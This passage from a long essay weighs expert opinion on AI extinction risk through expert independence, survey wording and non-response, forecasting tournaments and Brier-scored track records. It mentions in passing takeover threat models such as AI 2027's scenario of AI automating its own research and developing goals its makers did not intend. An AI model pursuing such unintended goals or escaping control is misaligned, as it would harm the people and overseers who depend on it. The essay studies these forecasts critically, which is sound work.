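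| A partly independent expert | 90% | 60% | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 86% |
| An independent expert as good as X | 80% | 20% | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |

The partly independent expert is more likely than the independent one to support X when X is right, but his support is much weaker evidence for X, because he would also support it 60% of the time when X is wrong.

The expert in the last row is *conditionally independent* of X, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing X's opinion doesn't help us predict Y's. Two such experts will still agree often, because both tend to be right. Goldman describes two ways an expert can have at least some of this independence. Y may have reached the belief without X's help, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, thought of objections X had overlooked, and found that the objections failed.

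A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose 20 people repeat what one expert told them, while two experts who worked separately say the opposite, and each of the three experts has a likelihood ratio of 4. Together, the 20 people multiply the odds by 4 and the two opponents divide them by 16, so a reader who started at even odds ends at a probability of 20%. Goldman gives the example of creationism. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a layperson to side with them, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions than the scientists do.

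The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two experts who have never influenced each other have often both learned from the same third person. But he accepts that a layperson can expect some independence among scientists who criticise one another's work.

### Who was independent in September?

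Semafor's headline that leading AI pioneers "reaffirm" an Anthropic researcher's warning encourages readers to treat the pioneers' statements as additional evidence. But some of the people speaking out that month were closely connected. The Los Angeles Times quotes Coxon as writing that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and Hubinger as writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger's post is good confirmation of what people at Anthropic believe, because he knows his colleagues and could have contradicted Coxon. It is weaker confirmation that AI could kill everyone, because the two men worked for the same company and probably relied on much of the same evidence and conversations.

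Hinton works for neither OpenAI nor Anthropic and had been warning about AI for years, so his concern is more independent of theirs. But the 10% figure is not independent, because he was judging a number already in the news when he called it not unreasonable. He told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported him as saying that there *is* a 10% chance. A reader who then lists Hubinger and Hinton as two forecasters who each arrived at 10% is counting the same number twice.

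The same goes for sceptics. If ten columnists dismiss the danger and each relies on LeCun's view that fears of an AI takeover are overblown, their combined opinion is about as much evidence as LeCun's alone. A columnist adds evidence only if she examined his reasons and would have said so if she had found them weak.

### The effective number of voices

Goldman's fractions suit a claim that is either true or false. When people estimate a quantity, such as a date, and someone averages their answers, a formula from statistics gives the number of independent people they are worth:

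effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. The value of r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair's errors are equally correlated.

If r is 0.1, ten people count as about five, 100 people as about nine, and 1,489 people as about ten. No number of people would count as more than ten, because the limit is 1 ÷ r. If r were 0.01, the 1,489 people would count as about 94, and if it were 0.3, as about three. In a large survey, r therefore matters far more than the number of people.

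Averaging many people's answers cancels out their individual errors but not the errors they share. AI researchers are likely to share errors because many had the same training, read the same well-known arguments, work for the same few employers or depend on the same funders. In a survey they also answer the same question, and its wording can bias all their answers in the same direction.

The value of r is rarely known. A survey shows how much experts differ from one another, but the error they share can be measured only once the outcome is known. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, studied the forecasts of 339 experts chosen by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. Neither half measures the error that all the experts may share.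 In METR's first trial with programmers, forecasts could be compared with the result. Economists and machine learning experts had made almost the same forecast, and both groups were wrong by more than 55 percentage points.

The formula measures how much evidence a group's opinions provide about the world. In a survey of what researchers think, each of the 1,489 answers counts in full, as long as the people who replied resemble those who did not.

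### The researchers' median of 10%

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the survey that people most often cite to show that AI researchers fear extinction. It surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which dates from December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. AI Impacts calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own list gives 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round.

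According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, which is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 26% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 25%.

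The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this doesn't show that researchers' fears doubled, because the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. In the pooled 2024 answers, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, barely enough to put the median there. The share in 2023 was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. The 2023 results appear both in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and in a journal article with the same title by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, so citing the two as separate evidence counts one survey twice.

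#### The people who did not reply

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post about the 2023 round, objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. The response rate was 15% in that round and 10% in the 2024 round. In 2024, about 760 people, just under 4% of everyone AI Impacts invited, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Any claim about the views of the nearly 18,000 who didn't reply is an inference.

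Grace defends that inference in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 data. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw questions about extinction. Women were less likely than others to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher risks. Most importantly, respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so a higher response rate among worried specialists cannot explain the result.

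That is a good reply to the charge of bias, though it doesn't cover unworried people who ignored the invitation for other reasons. It also weakens the survey as expert evidence. If people who have at most discussed the subject a few times give the same median as everyone else, the 5% reflects little special knowledge. Grace thinks the survey matters because it refutes the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. She does not claim that the 5% is a reliable forecast.

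#### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, so any large difference between the answers must come mostly from the wording. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% for the same outcome from people's inability to control AI. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

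Other surveys have found larger effects. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that another team asked a similar question and got a median of 2%. AI Impacts also mentions an experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower. Grace doubts that this finding will hold up, because nobody else has reported it and because many respondents in her own surveys gave answers well above 5%. Even so, people without practice with small probabilities may not have one fixed number in mind.

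Researchers' forecasts can differ by decades between two closely related questions. Portfolio reports that in 2024 researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines are 50% likely to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about the automation of every occupation. The gap was even wider in 2023, when Sandkühler and colleagues reported 2047 and 2116. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asks whether researchers really expect people to have such machines and leave them unused for several generations. He notes that the people who ran the survey were puzzled too.

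People who say AI is coming soon and people who say it is far away can both quote the same survey correctly, the first citing 2042 and the second 2098. If the two events would happen at about the same time, at least one of these dates must be wrong by 28 years or more. This is the kind of shared error that r measures, and inviting another 20,000 researchers would not remove it because they would read the same question wording.

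Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at an event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to almost the same question that AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023. The researchers' median was 5%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the audience having chosen to attend. The wording and answer format also differed slightly, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

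AI Impacts' sample, by contrast, probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The 3% who worry most about extinction

Sceptics can cite a survey by University College London (UCL), which seems to point the other way. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that the UCL team asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, and only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Another 4.0% mentioned the alignment and control of AI, which is closely related to existential risk. Since one answer could fall under several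 headings, at most 7.4% mentioned either existential risk or alignment and control.

The UCL and AI Impacts findings are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance at some unknown date, and thinks misinformation is already doing harm, can sensibly name misinformation as the greater worry. AI Impacts asked every respondent for a probability of extinction, whereas UCL counted only those who raised the subject themselves.

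AI Impacts got results closer to UCL's when it asked a more similar question. Portfolio reports that 83% of its respondents saw AI-assisted misinformation as a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Misinformation therefore ranked above runaway AI in both surveys. Karanam is right that headlines about extinction misrepresent what most researchers worry about. She does not claim that the answers predict anything, and they provide very little evidence of how likely extinction is.

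Non-response is a problem here too. AI Impacts criticises a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, apparently the same one, for its 4% response rate and for excluding about a fifth of completed answers. AI Impacts runs the rival survey, but anyone can check those figures.

### A poll of 103 researchers

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. Playtech.ro's headline rounded the first figure to almost 40%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Both figures are accurate, although "stopping" is a strong word for a temporary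 pause.

That majority consists of about 56 people. Even if Cybernews had drawn them at random from all AI researchers, the true share could easily lie between 45% and 65%, so the poll couldn't establish that a majority exists. Playtech.ro itself says the poll does not represent a consensus of the field.

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% of respondents preferred slower progress over the next five years and 34% preferred faster progress. The Cybernews figures might show that researchers became more cautious after the events of summer 2026, or they might reflect a different question or a different group of people. Too few people responded to tell which explanation is right.

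The poll does offer another example of how much the form of a question affects the answers. When Cybernews asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 20.4% chose misaligned AI, while only 4.0% of UCL's respondents raised alignment or control unprompted. Each answer gets a larger share when people choose from a few named categories than when they can answer an open question in dozens of ways.

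### What the forecasting panel said

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports a survey conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. FRI's panel is smaller than AI Impacts' sample, but FRI chose its members for their expertise and gives them precise questions with deadlines.

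The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. FRI also asked the panel for estimates under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and the experts' median was 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, and the experts' median was 10% by 2100.

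Insider.gr reports that assuming rapid progress roughly doubled the risk, while FRI reports a fivefold increase. Both are right, because Insider.gr compares the 10% with the overall figure of 5%, and FRI compares it with the 2% for slow progress.

The same panel gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, although superforecasters were less worried than experts about the largest disasters.

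| Who answered, and when | What the number measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: researchers, December 2024 | Chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts, mid-2026 | Chance that AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 5% (median) |
| The same experts | The same, if progress by 2030 is rapid | 10% (median) |
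| The same experts | Chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues: risk specialists, late 2025 | Chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities within five years, without new precautions | 21.5% (mean) |
| Karanam: researchers, 2025 or earlier | Share of answers that mention existential risk as a main worry | 3.4% |

Almost any extinction would involve the death of more than 10% of people, so if both groups had thought only about deaths, we would expect the FRI panel to give the higher number. But its 5% is half of AI Impacts' 10%. AI Impacts' respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment without mass death, or of disasters after 2100, or they may be more worried than the panel. The surveys differ in all these ways, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which explanation is right.

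Saeri and colleagues' number is higher mainly because $100 billion of losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. Their participants also saw one another's answers between rounds, which makes later agreement less independent. That agreement may still have been some evidence, because participants also saw the reasons for the answers and could reject them, as in the second of Goldman's two routes to independence.

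How far any of these groups deserves to be believed also depends on the accuracy of its earlier forecasts.

### How 10% became "kills us all"

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the AI Impacts result on television in November 2026. The institute warns that superintelligent AI built with current methods would end in catastrophe. TVW, a broadcaster in Washington state, quotes Scher as saying the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it.

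His number is right, but he left out half of the question. A world in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future would also count towards the 10%, so the median for extinction alone can't be above 10% and is probably lower. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. It would be accurate to say that half of the researchers who answered in late 2024 saw at least a 10% chance that AI would one day wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it.

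Scher and Hubinger both gave 10%, but Hubinger meant only extinction, within ten years. NDTV reported another 10%, saying that more than 270 experts gave that chance to a catastrophe within five years. These are Saeri and colleagues' experts, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they put 18 of 24 separate risks above 10%. NDTV seems to have turned that threshold into a single forecast. A reader who saw these figures might think that independent groups had agreed on 10%, when they had answered different questions.

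Professional forecasters can make this kind of mistake too. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first reported a 23% probability that AI progress would be rapid by 2030. It had asked what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best, and the average answer was 23%. An expert could expect 23% of her colleagues to say this and still think those colleagues would be wrong. FRI corrected the wording after criticism from readers, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

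### What an open letter shows

An open letter shows that some people were willing to support its text in public. The best-known one on AI, from 2023, is a single sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. A few of these names are enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist or AI executive takes the risk of extinction seriously.

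An open letter does not show what share of experts agree with it. If only 5% of 20,000 researchers held a view, its supporters could still collect 1,000 signatures, and their opponents could probably collect as many for the opposite view. Missing names don't reveal much either, since someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording, feared for her job or never seen the letter.

The 2023 statement also gives no probability of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%, since many people would consider even a 1% chance enough to make the risk a priority. It would therefore be a mistake to count signatures as votes for Hubinger's 10%.

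*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, is more informative in one way, because AI Impacts' survey probably underrepresents such people and they may have seen unreleased models. But they share a few employers, and many probably knew that colleagues had already signed. In Goldman's terms, it matters how many would have refused to sign if the worry behind the letter were mistaken, and a list of names cannot show that. People can also support the letter's call for pacing because they fear unemployment or an arms race, not only extinction.

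The 1,300 who signed would be 10% of a workforce of 13,000 but only 1% of a workforce of 130,000, and many of those who did not sign may agree with the letter. A confidential poll of every employee at those companies, published with its response rate, would come much closer to showing how many agree.

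## Weighing track records

To judge whether AI companies' staff tend to be right, a layperson has to compare their past predictions with what happened. Even a confidential poll of every company's staff would only reveal what they believe.

### How anyone can check an expert

Goldman rates track records highly, and he argues that a layperson can check some of an expert's past answers even though she has no trusted views of her own about the field. In his example, astronomers forecast an eclipse over Santa Fe, and anyone there on the day can see whether they were right. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a layperson can infer that this person has some knowledge or method that others lack, without learning what it is.

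The same reasoning applies to a mechanic who says which repair will restart a car, because the owner can watch the car start. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when each question has thousands of possible answers, but a few successes could be luck when the answer can only be yes or no, as with many forecasts about AI.

Goldman thinks an expert's good record can also support trust in other people. If experts with proven records trained someone or vouch for her, she probably has comparable knowledge. But he admits that laypeople seldom have the records they need. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert witness has been right.

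Later philosophers have also pointed out that a good expert can look worse than a mediocre one, because the best scientists may attempt only the hardest questions and experts may publicise their controversial opinions more than their safe ones. In *Track Records*, Alice Huang sets these problems aside and asks whether people could identify the experts by their track records even if everyone could see every record.

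In one simulation, scientists try to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist repeatedly tosses the coin, updates their opinion with some degree of error and predicts the next toss. In one version, the scientists use only their own tosses. In the other, they also move towards the opinions of colleagues with the best records. Over 600 runs, the scientists who followed the best records were less accurate on average, and being consulted most was a less reliable sign of being right.

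Huang traces this to early luck. After a few tosses, many of the best records belong to scientists who were just lucky. Others adopt their opinions, and soon everyone thinks so much alike that it is hard to tell good scientists from bad by their later predictions. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone. It improved a little when half of them chose their advisers at random.

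Huang warns against reading too much into a simple simulation. A similar model by Bruner and Holman, in which agents learn more slowly whom to trust, gave more encouraging results. The simulated scientists in Huang's model also gather evidence themselves, which most laypeople don't. Still, it would be unwise to choose an authority on AI because of two or three well-known correct predictions. And when colleagues have copied a successful forecaster, readers can't tell from their records which of them has the skill.

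### Building and scoring a record

A fair record includes every dated, checkable claim a person made in the relevant field, because the claims people remember are usually the most spectacular successes or failures. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents it as a credential for his later work, saying "He got it all right" before conceding a few misses. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) rates all 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and finds 19 totally correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven totally wrong. Getting 54% totally correct is impressive for a forecast written before ChatGPT existed, but it is far from getting everything right. The share of totally correct predictions also fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024.

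The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes a complete record of its forecasts. By its own grading, 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. How good a 48% success rate is depends on how bold the forecasts were. Being right half the time is no better than chance when two outcomes are equally likely, but it is very good when the task is to name next year's winner from among 20 candidates.

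Forecasts that come with probabilities allow a better score. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Huang subtracts the score from 1, so that higher is better. Anyone comparing scores from two sources should check whether each source treats higher or lower as better.

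Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked 421 people, among other things, how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.49 and about 0.12, which average 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would have scored. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

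As *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains, a low Brier score requires both calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose ten laboratories each promise a new model by June and only one delivers. A forecaster who gave each a 10% chance was perfectly calibrated and would score 0.09, but her forecasts gave no indication of which laboratory would deliver. One who gave the successful laboratory a 60% chance and the others 5% each would score about 0.02.

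#### How many questions it takes

The scores of good and ordinary forecasters often differ by only a few hundredths. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives pooled scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, prediction markets on sport beat a constant answer of 50% by only 0.04. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions were about geopolitics, professional forecasters beat a similarly simple baseline by 0.13.

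Chance can easily produce a gap of 0.04 in a short record. Suppose two people answer the same questions, and the difference between their squared errors varies from one question to the next with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an average, is 0.25 divided by the square root of the number of questions. By the usual rule of thumb, a gap should be at least two standard errors before anyone takes it for skill, so the number of questions needed is

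(2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.04)² ≈ 156

A gap of 0.13 would need only about 15 questions. These figures assume that the questions are unrelated, and more are needed if many of them depend on the same trend. Hardly any public commentator on AI has made 156 precise forecasts, let alone answered the same 156 questions as a rival.

#### Comparing the record with a simple rule

A forecaster's score means little until we know how hard the questions were. Someone who predicts every month that London will have no earthquake will have an excellent record without needing to know any geology. One check is to compare the forecaster's score with that of a mechanical rule on the same questions, such as always predicting that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue.

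The predictions in a track record should also resemble the claim in dispute. Skill at predicting next year's test scores is decent evidence that someone can predict the scores for the year after, weaker evidence that they can predict jobs in 2035, and weaker still that they can predict extinction. Waiting will not produce a useful record on extinction itself. If one person puts the risk at 10% over a decade, another puts it at zero, and humanity survives the decade, that outcome favours the second by a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1.

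### The tournament of 2022

A tournament avoids several of these problems because everyone answers the same questions and nobody can choose the easy ones. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological risks. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much.

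The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

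Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, though not the trend algorithm. A layperson who wants a forecast for next year should therefore look at the current trend first, and should prefer a panel's median to any one member's opinion.

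FRI also found that the accurate forecasters held much the same views about humanity's survival as the less accurate ones. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero.

Within the tournament, the more skilful forecasters were neither more nor less worried about AI, which removes an argument that people on both sides like to use. A sceptic, for example, might say that superforecasters' lower estimates of the danger are more credible than the specialists' because superforecasters are more skilful. However, 38 questions measure skill only roughly. With the standard deviation assumed above, two people's Brier scores would have to differ by about 0.08 to stand out from chance, so the tournament could miss a real but modest correlation. FRI claims only that the short-run results provide limited evidence so far about whose long-run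 views to believe. More of the questions will be resolved in 2030.

### Four surprises about AI

The two groups were equally accurate overall, but their accuracy differed on AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave in 2022 to what later happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks of competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
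|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups did badly. If these forecasts are treated as answers to yes-or-no questions, the specialists' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out these results because they were surprising, so they are better evidence of the direction of the errors than of either group's general skill.

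The last column gives the likelihood ratios for the specialists' view of AI over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65. A reader who thought the two views equally credible in 2022 would now give the specialists' view a probability of 98.5%.

But the results are not independent. The same improvement in language models raised all four scores, so someone who underestimated that improvement would have missed all four. If the specialists had given rapid progress a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10%, and both groups knew rapid progress would bring all four results, the combined ratio would be only 2.5. The reader would then move from 50% to about 71%. The true ratio is between 2.5 and 65, probably much nearer 2.5.

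The questions about climate technology are a further reason for caution. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but here they were less accurate. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and those in AI were more accurate because AI happened to progress quickly.

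Forecasters have underestimated AI more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores on MATH and similar benchmarks, and the actual scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", near the highest they had thought possible.

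### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made the same kind of mistake in late 2025, when it forecast the best score that AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

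The panel's forecast was four or five years too slow, but the miss is less dramatic than it sounds, as a reader pointed out in a comment. The set contained only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five problems and 14% means about two. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI systems had solved. Five problems out of 15 is a small sample from which to judge anyone.

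People who expected rapid progress did better in the survey that Epoch AI analysed. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI, recruited most of the 421 respondents from its own followers. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
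| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

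The survey's respondents were close on most of the benchmarks, but underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. So people who forecast test scores well can still misjudge the consequences. The results also don't show whose longer-term view is right, because respondents who expected all-capable machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. A person can predict the next year's scores correctly and still think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close such machines are.

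#### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of very rapid progress is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but they included details that were individually unlikely. It is therefore fair to judge them on the dates, but not to treat each detail as something they expected.

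The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For measurable quantities, the team divided actual progress by predicted progress and concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. It judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, although the race between companies was closer than it had expected.

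OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Faulty tests, which OpenAI later found in an audit of the benchmark, may explain some of this miss. AI also sped up AI research less than the scenario predicted. The team's estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the scenario's start, mainly because it had since lowered its estimate for early 2025.

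The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project first averaged within categories and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which grew roughly as predicted. The team prefers the lower figure because computing power is a weaker indicator of how capable AI has become. That seems reasonable, and it isn't self-serving, since the higher figures would have made the scenario look more accurate.

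The team had to decide what it had predicted for one measure, METR's time horizons for coding. These were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve it had originally published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 could see only the published curve, so 0.66 is the better figure for judging the forecast, while 1.04 is better for judging the model behind it.

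At 65% of the pace, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it estimates mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead. The grading supports the claim that AI progress was fast in 2025. It doesn't test the leap, which was not due to begin until 2027, or the scenario's account of AI developing goals its makers did not intend. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can yet check a claim that a model is aligned the way they can check a test score.

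Another comment there quotes a post-mortem of researcher Ajeya Cotra's influential forecast of when AI would transform the world. She was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power their money would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%, and this error was enough to make the whole estimate wrong. Cotra had named that figure as her least certain. She also came third out of 421 in the 2025 survey, so a large error in a long-range model doesn't show that someone is bad at forecasting the next year.

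*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) sorts the essay's main predictions into three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. A record of four verdicts is still too short to justify much trust or distrust.

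### Should anyone defer to Yudkowsky?

The most thorough argument about one person's record concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by 2022 thought AI was almost certain to cause human extinction. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

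Two of his examples are failed predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
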